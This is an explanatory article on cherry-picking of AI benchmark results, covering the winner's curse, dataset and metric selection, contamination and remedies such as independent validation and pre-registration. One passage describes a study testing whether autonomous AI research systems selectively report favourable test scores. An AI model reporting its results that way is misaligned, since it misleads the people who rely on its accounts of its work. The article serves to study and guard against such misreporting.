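# Cherry-picking of metrics in AI model development, and how independent validation and pre-registered evaluation guard against it

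## What selective reporting of results is

Selective reporting, or cherry-picking, is publishing only some results, chosen knowingly or not because they are favourable. In artificial intelligence (AI) development, these results are mostly test scores. The developer of a model, usually a company and sometimes a research group, runs the tests, has all the scores and normally publishes the first ones, so it decides which scores outsiders see. Medicine and psychology had the same problem with clinical trials and laboratory experiments long before AI did. Two safeguards recur across these fields. In independent validation, an organisation separate from the developer checks or reruns the tests. In pre-registration, the developer files a time-stamped test plan before seeing any results.

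### How a model gets its published scores

During training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model handles large amounts of text, code or images well. Staff then run the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 publications on the weaknesses of AI tests, traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that surveyors used as a reference point for heights. Benchmarks are fairly cheap and quick, and developers may run them throughout development.

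Running a model on a benchmark produces a metric, such as accuracy, the percentage of answers the model got right. The result depends partly on the harness, the software and settings used to run the model on the benchmark. These include the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, and the limits on time and on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its earlier Claude models had struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even when the harness supplied extra tools, while its new Claude Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots alone. The baseline is the rival model or method that the developer compares with the new one. A variant is one of several versions of a model that the developer tests before release.

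The developer picks some of these scores for a release announcement. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, argue that press releases and company blog posts now largely define the state of the art, as peer-reviewed papers once did. They think the published benchmarks are unlikely to match a company's full internal suite, and treat them as a subset curated for outside readers. The Fable 5 announcement takes a common form, with one table comparing the model to leading rivals, a claim that it leads on nearly all tested benchmarks, and a pointer to a longer technical document, the system card, for the detailed suite of tests. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) opens with feats, including a 30-hour formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a developer can select such feats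 as freely as it selects scores.

The press then repeats the numbers. The Decoder, a trade news site, reported that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks, against 69.2% for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Baack and colleagues cite an analysis by Nielsen, who found that industry sources tend to lead media coverage of AI and that reporters often take claims about the technology at face value. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan observed in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that people use benchmark results to decide which laboratory is ahead and which model to use. Regulators also have an interest in the results, because the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to classify general-purpose models by risk.

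### An example with three benchmarks

Suppose that two invented models, A and B, take the same three tests under the same conditions.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Mean of all three | Mean without benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 71 | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Model B | 76 | 66 | 70 | 70.7 | 73.0 |

B has the slightly higher average. If A's developer leaves out the second benchmark, A wins both of the remaining tests and leads by 2.5 points on average, and every number in the shorter table is still true. B's developer can likewise leave out the first benchmark and report an average of 68 against A's 65.5. Of the seven possible selections of one or more results, three give A the higher average and four give it to B.

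A developer who publishes the full table can still choose how to summarize the scores. The median, the middle of the three scores, is 71 for A and 70 for B, so the developer can report a win for A by using medians instead of means.

### Where the choices arise

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) catalogues more than forty ways to make a model look better than it is without outright fraud. It sorts them into three families: contamination, in which test material leaks into the model; cherry-picking, in which developers choose favourable tests, settings or comparisons; and misreporting, in which developers give misleading descriptions of what they did or found. Selective reporting is mainly a form of cherry-picking, and it can occur at several points.

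The most visible form of selective reporting is the choice of benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that when several benchmarks exist, researchers may pick the ones on which their models do best. They can often choose between datasets within a benchmark too. SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software for models to repair, exists in its original form and as SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset, and scores on the two are not interchangeable.

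The choice of metric can reverse a ranking in practice as well as in the invented example. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) re-examined a comparison on LIT-PCBA, a benchmark for software that picks out molecules likely to bind to a protein. A published method called CHEESE had appeared to benefit from using the molecules' three-dimensional shape. The advantage vanished when the paper reported both the mean and the median and scaled each score to the highest value possible for its protein.

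Evaluation settings can change how models compare because they affect some models more than others. Anthropic found that letting models keep notes in a file while playing the game Slay the Spire improved Fable 5's play three times as much as Opus 4.8's. A comparison with the file would therefore show a wider gap than one without it. The choice of competitors can also change a comparison. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that, unless a field has an obvious leader, researchers typically choose the competitors themselves and usually re-score them alongside their own model.

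A developer may also choose among variants of a model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A table assembled that way combines scores that no single model achieved. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents a related practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where developers could submit several versions anonymously and keep the best.

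Timing is the last of these choices and leaves the least evidence. A developer can stop testing after a good run, delay an announcement until some variant leads, or keep quoting a rival's old score after the rival has improved.

### Faults that selective reporting is not

Selective reporting is one of several faults that produce misleading scores. Roughly speaking, it differs from the others because publishing every result would fix the problem, at least for readers who study the whole record.

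Fabrication fails that test because the numbers are false. In the example, A's developer would be fabricating if it reported 68 for the second benchmark, where the model scored 60. Chan thinks outright fraud is rare among AI companies.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies, in the training data. A contaminated score is genuine but partly reflects memory. Eriksson and colleagues describe a test in which Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from the programming site Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later. A complete table of contaminated scores would mislead just as much as a partial one. Outsiders often have little evidence of whether a model was trained on a test. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI funded the mathematics test FrontierMath, promised only verbally not to train on it, and kept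 the arrangement secret until the release of o3, a model it advertised partly on its FrontierMath result.

Baack and colleagues place training towards a benchmark on the same scale as contamination, as the less severe case. The developer has no test items in the training data but knows the format and style of the questions and prepares the model for them. The resulting score is a poor guide to performance on other work, even if the developer reports it honestly.

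A benchmark may also measure the wrong thing. Eriksson and colleagues' review includes a study of a model that identified collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy, but had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Somebody had to look at the images to discover this, because reporting more scores would not have exposed it.

Contamination and selective reporting reinforce each other. Contamination raises a model's score on a benchmark, and developers have a reason to announce high scores, so they tend to select the least trustworthy tests.

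### When a developer drops a benchmark

Selective reporting is hardest to distinguish from legitimate omission when a developer has a good reason to stop reporting a test. Some benchmarks turn out to be faulty. Others become saturated, meaning that the leading models all score close to the maximum, so leaving them out deprives readers of very little information.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had curated in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. First, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found material flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, mostly tests that rejected correct fixes or required features the task description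 never mentioned. Second, every leading model it tested, including its own, could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks.

The case for dropping the test is strong. The audit found errors in 82 of the 138 problems it covered, or 59.4%. That is not the error rate of the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only problems a model often failed, but those 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Further gains would have come largely from models that remembered the answers.

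Yet OpenAI knew how its own models and its rivals' models scored when it made the decision. Developers also go on using benchmarks in which faults are easy to find. Baack and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse published a review estimating that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with the published literature. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test in model announcements came after the review. If developers tolerate faults in some benchmarks but cite faults as a reason to abandon others, faults alone do not explain which benchmarks they abandon.

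OpenAI published its reasons and recommended that everyone use SWE-bench Pro instead. Four months later, an Anthropic model led GPT-5.5 by more than 20 points on that test in The Decoder's figures, so the switch gave OpenAI no lasting advantage in the rankings. If OpenAI had dropped the old benchmark silently, the decision would have been much harder to judge, because readers can't tell from a missing row in a table whether the benchmark was faulty or the score was disappointing.

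### Why no intent to deceive is needed

Statisticians use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many small decisions an analyst has to make, such as how to treat missing values or outliers. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) explains that this flexibility, combined with selective reporting, produces false positives and inflated effects. Each decision may be defensible by itself, but problems arise when analysts make these decisions after seeing which answer looks better.

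*One prompt is not enough* (2026) found this pattern in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search and sort it. For each model and task, the study compared the developer's reported score with the model's scores across a range of plausible prompts. Most models had reported scores above the median for those prompts. The developers need not have intended to mislead anyone, since a team that tries several prompts during development will naturally report the result from the one that worked best.

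A comparison can also mislead when a developer lacks up-to-date scores for a rival's model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4 using figures that OpenAI had published in March 2023. Chan found that a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. He did not think Anthropic's choice was unreasonable, because the figures were OpenAI's own, a footnote mentioned higher ones from Microsoft researchers, and OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores.

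Software can select results without any human motive. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines AI systems that carry out research projects by themselves, and checks for selective reporting without considering intent. The experimenters rearrange the scores so that the candidates with the best training and validation results have the worst final test results, and vice versa. A system that persistently prefers the candidates with high test scores, despite their poor training and validation results, is reporting selectively.

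### Why the published table does not reveal the selection

A reader who sees that model A beat model B by 80 to 76 on one benchmark and 71 to 70 on another cannot tell whether the developer ran two benchmarks or thirty. Rerunning the tests would help, but developers of proprietary models seldom publish everything an outsider would need. Selective reporting also leaves no reliable statistical trace.

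Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proved a result of this kind for t-statistics, which express an estimated effect relative to its uncertainty. Suppose that each researcher in a field measures a true effect twice, with random error, and reports the larger figure. If the true effects follow a standard normal distribution, the reported figures are distributed as

Z₁ + max(Z₂, Z₃),

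where the Zs are independent standard normal variables, Z₁ is the true effect and the maximum is the error that survives the picking. Now take an honest field in which the true effects are themselves distributed as max(Z₂, Z₃) and Z₁ is ordinary error. The sum is the same, so the published figures are distributed identically, and no test applied to them can separate the two fields. Faridani extends the argument to the largest of *k* results with correlation ρ. The picking is undetectable whenever the true effects contain an independent normal component with variance of at least (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/*k*). For uncorrelated results that threshold stays below 1 however many attempts the researcher makes.

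Some kinds of selective reporting can be detected in the reported results. When researchers try again only if their first result misses the threshold for statistical significance, they create a visible jump in the number of results at that threshold. But detecting the jump requires a large collection of results, and a model's release table may contain only a dozen scores.

Pooling many incomplete tables of results does not recover the missing scores. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) took known scores for 30 models, hid about three-quarters of them and ranked the models on the rest. Hiding scores at random moved models an average of 3.7 places from their positions in the full ranking, and hiding mostly low scores moved them 5 places. These shifts could be measured only because the hidden scores were known, which is not the case for scores that developers never report.

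To correct for selection, a reader needs to know how many results the developer had to choose from. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) models a reporter who publishes the best few results from a larger set. In this model, the margin of improvement that rules out a false claim depends on the ratio of results published to results obtained. Readers can count the published results, but the total stays in the developer's records.

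## How choosing the best result inflates a score

A benchmark score is an estimate. If a model can answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind, its score on any 500 of them will usually be a little above or below 70%, because some sets of questions happen to suit it better than others. A developer who tests several variants and publishes the highest score will tend to pick one that was lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize wins it and pays too much. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decisions where people rank their options by uncertain estimates of value.

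### The best of several equal results

The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their mean. If the results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The standard deviation of a test score is called its standard error, and for a model with true accuracy *p* on *n* questions it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A true accuracy of 70% on 500 questions gives √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points.

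Suppose a developer tests two variants that are equally good. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

max(X₁, X₂) = (X₁ + X₂)/2 + |X₁ − X₂|/2.

The better of two scores equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average is correct in the long run, so all the inflation comes from the distance. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same true value and standard deviation σ, their difference has standard deviation √2 σ, or about 1.41σ. The average size of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The better score therefore exceeds the true value by half of 0.80 × 1.41σ, or about 0.56σ, on average.

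With N variants it is easier to start from a probability. Measure each result in standard deviations from the mean, and let Φ(x) be the chance that one result falls below x. The highest of N independent results is below x only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(x)ᴺ. Averaging over that distribution gives the expected maximum,

m(N) = N ∫ x Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The integral has no simple solution for large N, but a computer can evaluate it in a few lines of code, as *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) demonstrates.

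| Equal variants tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Inflation at 70% accuracy on 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 points |

A developer who tests ten such variants can expect to report about 73% for a model whose true accuracy is 70%. Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants, and going from ten to fifty adds only about 1.5 points. A common approximation, √(2 ln N), overestimates m(N) when N is small, giving 2.15 instead of 1.54 for ten results.

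Suppose a rival has an equally good model and tests it once. Each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest, so, ignoring ties, the developer with ten variants has a ten in eleven chance of winning. A longer test would shrink the margin of victory, but the developer would win just as often. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the inflation takes four times as many questions.

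The inflation also grows with the computing power used for testing. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), an analysis of software that builds prediction models automatically, points out that a system that picks its best candidate by test score will appear to benefit more from extra computing power than it really does, because more power lets it try more candidates.

### What the calculation assumes

The table assumes that the variants are equally good and that their errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Real comparisons break all of these assumptions to some degree, which often makes the inflation smaller.

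Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this inflation on public leaderboards. Their snapshot of SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries scored on 500 tasks, with two tied for first at 79.2%. If all the entries were equally good and their results independent, the winning score would be inflated by nearly 5 points. Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation at 0.9 points. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the entries again on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set, adjusting for the smaller size of the samples.

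An inflation of 0.9 points is large for that leaderboard, where 7 of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a set of only 50 tasks. To test the method, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winners' first scores were too high by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. Ranking the entries was enough to cause this inflation, even without anyone hiding results.

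One reason for the smaller figure is that the entries differ in quality, and a variant that is clearly the best will usually win without luck. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three options whose estimates each have a standard deviation of one. When the true values are equal, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The overstatement falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.21 when they are two apart, while the chance of choosing the truly best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 92%. Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation, so the overstatement shrinks more slowly than they first thought.

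The entries also take the same test. Part of each score's error then comes from the questions themselves, and an easy set raises everyone's score. *Winning by Peeking* notes that an error common to all candidates cancels out when someone picks the highest. If the errors have correlation ρ, only a part with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ) differs from one variant to another, and the expected inflation becomes

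σ √(1 − ρ) m(N).

A correlation of 0.75 between the scores of ten variants would halve the inflation, from 3.2 points to 1.6. Such correlations are plausible for variants of a single model, which will get many of the same questions right.

In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) compared testing every configuration of a model on the same questions with testing each on separate questions. They ran a small language model on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, in eight configurations that differed in the prompt and in how much randomness went into the answers. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the highest score exceeded the true accuracy of the best configuration by 3.09 points on average. When each answered its own eight questions, 64 in total, the excess was 18.87 points.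 The excess grew partly because the shorter tests made each score 2.8 times as noisy, and partly because configurations tested on separate questions have no shared error to cancel.

The normal distribution is a good approximation for tests with hundreds of questions and middling scores. It works badly for short tests and for models near 100%, whose scores have little room to rise by luck. In pools where every candidate was more than 95% accurate, Viakhirev and colleagues found an inflation of 2.1 to 2.4 points on eight-question tests, while a normal model predicted 7.6 to 7.9. Choosing the best result still inflates scores on average when they are not normally distributed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a proof that the highest of several independent results from the same distribution exceeds its mean on average, as long as the results vary.

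Unequal errors matter because a noisier score is more likely to rank first by luck. Viakhirev and colleagues proved a limit on the inflation that holds even if the errors are not normally distributed or differ in size. For N independent results, the inflation cannot exceed √((N − 1)/(2N)) times the square root of the sum of their variances (squared standard deviations). For the ten variants in the example, the limit is 4.3 points, compared with the 3.2 expected under a normal distribution.

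### Noise and real differences

When variants differ in quality, a winner's lead is partly luck and partly merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the split. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the variants' true accuracies and *e* the standard deviation of the independent error in each score. If both are normal, the share of the winner's lead over the average variant that is real is, on average,

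h² = s²/(s² + e²).

Suppose the true accuracies of ten variants have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each score has the 2-point standard error of the running example. The best score will be about 3.5 points above the average. Only about 0.7 of those points reflect higher true accuracy, and the other 2.8 will disappear when the developer tests the winner on fresh data, meaning questions that weren't used to choose it.

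Hu and Tang observed this in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores higher than the old one. They also tested the resulting instructions on 600 held-out questions, which the systems never used for selection. In a pre-registered study, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection questions than on the held-out ones when the system selected on 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it selected on 256. These systems reuse the same questions every round, so the inflation builds up over many choices and can be larger than from a single pick among ten.

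Differences that look like pure noise can be partly real. Viakhirev and colleagues tested sixteen image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. Even over the full pool of 997 images, their accuracies differed by up to 2.4 points. Most of the best seed's apparent advantage was luck, but part of it was a real difference in accuracy.

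A developer who publishes the best of several variants might fairly argue that the chosen variant is the one people will use and that it really is better. Whether this defence holds depends on what the developer reports. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which candidate looked best during a search from how well the chosen candidate will perform on fresh data. The developer can release the winner and still report its score on new questions, which removes the inflation due to chance and keeps the real gain.

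New questions of the same kind will not show whether a gain extends to other work. If a developer picks the variant that is truly best at short factual questions, new factual questions will confirm its lead, even if it is worse than the others at writing code. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports that the model with the highest average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on six benchmarks, ranked 441st out of 4,576 on MATH, the leaderboard's mathematics test. Finding this sort of weakness takes a different test, whereas finding noise takes only more questions. The dispute over Chatbot Arena scores is partly about whether developers there selected variants that scored well by chance or variants with a real but narrow strength.

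### Picking datasets when nothing has improved

Developers choose among datasets as well as among variants. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Junpei Komiyama and Takanori Maehara ask how easily a reporter can claim progress by choosing datasets when there is none. In their model, the reporter compares a new algorithm with an old one on N datasets and sees all the results before choosing which to publish. Each result is the improvement on one dataset, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. The mean is zero because the new algorithm is no better than the old one.

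Readers judge the published results by a p-value, the probability of an average improvement at least as large as the reported one if the true improvement were zero. By convention, they call a result significant if its p-value is below a threshold α, often 0.05. The p-value is correct only if the reporter chose the datasets without looking at the results.

If the reporter publishes a single dataset, the arithmetic is short. Each result has a probability of 1 − α of failing to reach significance, so all N fail with probability (1 − α)ᴺ. The reporter therefore finds at least one significant result with probability

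1 − (1 − α)ᴺ.

With α = 0.05 this is 40% for 10 datasets, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50.

Requiring more than one dataset, though reasonable, doesn't solve the problem, because a reporter can still choose which results to publish. If a reporter publishes the better half of the results from 20 datasets, those ten average about 0.77 standard deviations above zero. The average of ten unselected results has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or 0.32, so 0.77 is about 2.4 standard deviations from zero, and the p-value is about 0.008.

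| Datasets tried | Datasets published | Typical average of those published | Average needed for p below 0.05 | p-value of the typical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.00000001 |

The false claim becomes more convincing as the number of datasets grows. In an honest report, chance results cancel out as they accumulate, so the average needed for significance falls in proportion to 1/√n, where *n* is the number of datasets published. But a selective reporter has thrown out the bad results, so the reported average stays near 0.8 however many datasets there are.

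Komiyama and Maehara prove this for any reporter who publishes less than half of the results. Let the published share be at most 1/2 − ε. If the number published is at least both log(1/δ)/(2ε²) and 8 log(1/α)/ε², the reporter can obtain a p-value of α or less with probability at least 1 − δ. The printed theorem has "at least δ", but this is a slip, since the proof gives 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the reporter therefore succeeds at least 95% of the time. The required number of datasets is very conservative. For a reporter who publishes 40% of the results, with α = 0.05, it is about 2,400, though ten out of twenty are typically enough in the example above.

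The same paper also compares two standard classification methods, logistic regression and gradient boosting, on 66 real datasets. Gradient boosting was better on average, but someone who published only the results from the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression could claim that logistic regression was better, with a p-value of about 0.0026. Logistic regression may really suit those five datasets, in which case rerunning the tests on them would confirm every published number, but the claim that it is better on datasets in general would still be false.

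### A stricter p-value and its costs

One way to account for this selection is Komiyama and Maehara's conservative p-value, which assumes that the published results are the best ones the reporter had. If *n* of *N* results were published, a reader simulates *N* results with no true improvement, averages the highest *n*, and repeats this many times. The conservative p-value is the share of simulations in which that average is at least as high as the published one. If ten results chosen from 20 average 0.77, the p-value is about 0.5, so they provide no evidence of an improvement.

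The calculation depends heavily on the number of withheld results, which readers rarely know. A reader who assumed the reporter had tried only 12 datasets would calculate a conservative p-value of roughly 0.05 for the same ten results.

The conservative test also penalises honest reporters. A developer who has made a real improvement of 0.8 standard deviations might publish results on ten datasets picked without looking at the results. The ordinary test detects the improvement about 81% of the time. If readers apply the conservative test because the developer might have picked the ten from 20, the average improvement must reach about 1.2 standard deviations instead of 0.52, and the test detects the improvement only about 10% of the time. The loss is worse when the published share is smaller. Komiyama and Maehara prove a result implying that when a developer publishes one result in ten, the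 conservative test will miss an improvement of less than about 1.3 standard deviations more than half the time. They prefer to have an inspector test additional datasets after publication, which doesn't require knowing how many results were withheld and loses less power to detect real improvements.

Statisticians have since developed less conservative corrections. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, introduced one that works with any dependence between the candidates and adapts to the amount of selection bias, so a clear winner's score need not receive the full correction. Such methods, like the one Xu and colleagues applied to leaderboards, require the results of all the candidates, not only the winner's.

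### How correlated benchmarks change the answer

Benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so a developer with twenty of them has fewer than twenty independent chances of a good result. Sha and Zhao estimated that the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard behave like roughly two independent measures. Scores on two of the six, MMLU-Pro and the reasoning test BBH, had a correlation of 0.96 across 4,576 models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) similarly found that a single underlying factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores among 421 models on a different collection of benchmarks.

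The formula for correlated errors can be used to estimate how much a developer gains by choosing the better of two benchmark scores. If scores are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average model, the better of a model's scores on two independent benchmarks is expected to be 0.56 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.96, as between BBH and MMLU-Pro, the figure drops to 0.11, so choosing between those two gains a developer very little.

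Correlation creates a separate problem for p-values. Suppose that a reporter publishes all ten results, that there is no true improvement, and that each pair of results has a correlation of 0.5. Random errors then tend to push all ten results in the same direction, so they do not average out as they would if the results were independent. The ordinary p-value falls below 0.05 about 24% of the time, even without selection.

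A high correlation across all models can also hide a trade-off within a smaller group. Across all 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64, so models that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other. They attribute the reversal to model size, because larger models do better on both tests, which masks the trade-off. With a correlation of −0.64, the better of the two scores would average 0.72 standard deviations above the mean, more than with independent benchmarks. Release announcements mostly compare leading models, so correlations across thousands of models of all sizes may understate how much a developer can gain by choosing which benchmark to report.

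## Choosing which benchmarks and datasets to report

In 2025, developers' release announcements had few benchmarks in common. Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models that year. They chose seven Western organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four Chinese ones, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, based on their standing on Chatbot Arena and in Stanford University's AI Index. They covered press releases and company blog posts but excluded system cards and research papers.

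### Benchmarks in the announcements of 2025

Of the 139 releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they highlighted 231 different ones. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed. The tenth most popular appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers chose independently, two releases picked at random would both include AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time.

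Different groups of developers also favour different tests. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, ranked first for models whose weights anyone can download and fourteenth for closed models.

Developers disagree about what the same benchmark measures. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have all used it as a test of reasoning. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba has listed it under "post-training" and "text". Baack and colleagues found similar inconsistencies for every benchmark they examined. A reader who compares the "reasoning" scores in two announcements may therefore be comparing scores from a programming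 test and a science exam.

Some developers also write the benchmarks, so they choose the questions as well as whether to publish the result. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks created wholly or partly by a developer that then reported its own model's score on them. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

### How far the choice of datasets can go

Researchers have measured how much selective reporting can change a comparison by taking a complete table of results and choosing from it as a cherry-picking developer would.

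In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of datasets can improve the ranking of methods that predict the next values in a series, such as monthly sales. They ran 13 methods, seven classical and six based on neural networks, on 13 datasets that forecasting papers commonly use. For each method, they then searched the possible subsets of datasets for the ones on which it ranked highest. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13. When each method was judged on its best four, six of the 13 methods (46%) came first and ten (77%) came in the top three.

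With three datasets, a selective author could make 54% of the methods rank first and 92%, all but one, rank in the top three. Papers that introduce new forecasting methods typically use between three and six datasets. Roque and colleagues found that testing on six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of wrongly naming a method the best by about 40%. But even with six, a selective author could still put 77% of the methods in the top three. The neural network Informer, which ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, could come first on as many as five well-chosen ones.

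These percentages are the most that someone could achieve by picking datasets after seeing all the results. They do not show that researchers picked datasets this way for any forecasting paper.

In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) asked how bad an idea could be and still look good. Their archive then held 85 datasets for classifying series such as heartbeats or the outlines of leaves. The standard baseline gives each new series the label of the most similar one in the training data. Dau and colleagues invented a rival method, "FQT", and wrote a mock results section using real numbers. FQT beat the baseline on all 20 datasets reported, lowering the error rate by between 0.8 and 6.8 percentage points.

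First Quarter Truncation (FQT) is the baseline method applied after deleting the first quarter of every series. Counting only improvements of at least one point as wins, FQT beat the baseline on 19 of the 85 datasets and lost or drew on the other 66. The mock table listed all 19 wins, plus one improvement of less than one point. The losses were generally larger than the wins, and on one set of medical images the error rate rose by 23 points.

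Readers would probably be suspicious of a method that throws away a quarter of the data, but Dau and colleagues reply that many algorithms that look more respectable have the same pattern of results, doing a little better on a few datasets and a lot worse on most. They also quote real papers that tested on 22 or 48 of the archive's datasets without explaining the choice, though they do not accuse these papers of cherry-picking. There can be good reasons to use a subset, and they praise one group that explained it had chosen 17 small datasets because its algorithm was slow.

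Selection can also reverse a comparison between two methods that people use, unlike FQT, which was a straw man. In the 66-dataset comparison in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, five chosen datasets made logistic regression look better than gradient boosting. Komiyama and Maehara scored each method on a scale where 0 means doing no better than always guessing the most common answer and 1 means getting everything right. Across all 66 datasets, gradient boosting was ahead by an average of 0.13. But when an inspector compared the five published results with results on five datasets drawn at random from the 66, a statistical test detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials.

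The choice of tasks can also change which language model ranks first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 55 models by their scores on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, then a leading test of language understanding. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners. Six winners is a much smaller share of this field than of the 13 forecasting methods, partly because each set can have only one winner however many models compete. The order below first place was far less stable, with almost 60 different versions of the top three across the 70 sets.

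Dehghani and colleagues found that leaving out one task could change the winner on Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that read long inputs. The model with the best overall score won because it had no serious weakness, although it did not come first on any individual task. *Position* (2026), a paper about claims to the state of the art, accepts that average scores help people find good models but argues that they do not justify claiming general superiority.

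### Choosing a metric and an averaging rule

A developer that reports every dataset still has to choose a metric for each test and then reduce the results to a few numbers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) gives an extreme case from cybersecurity of how much the scoring method can change a result. The model Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on a multiple-choice test when software searched its written replies for an answer, and 86.6% when the software checked which option the model assigned the highest probability.

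The developer then needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose two coding agents, C and D, each try to speed up four programs. A score of 1 means the agent's version runs as fast as an expert's, and 0.5 means half as fast. C scores 1.2 on three programs and 0.1 on the fourth, while D scores 0.8 on all four.

| Way of combining the four scores | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.93 | 0.80 |
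| Share of programs at least as fast as the expert's | 75% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Harmonic mean, with scores below 0.5 raised to 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

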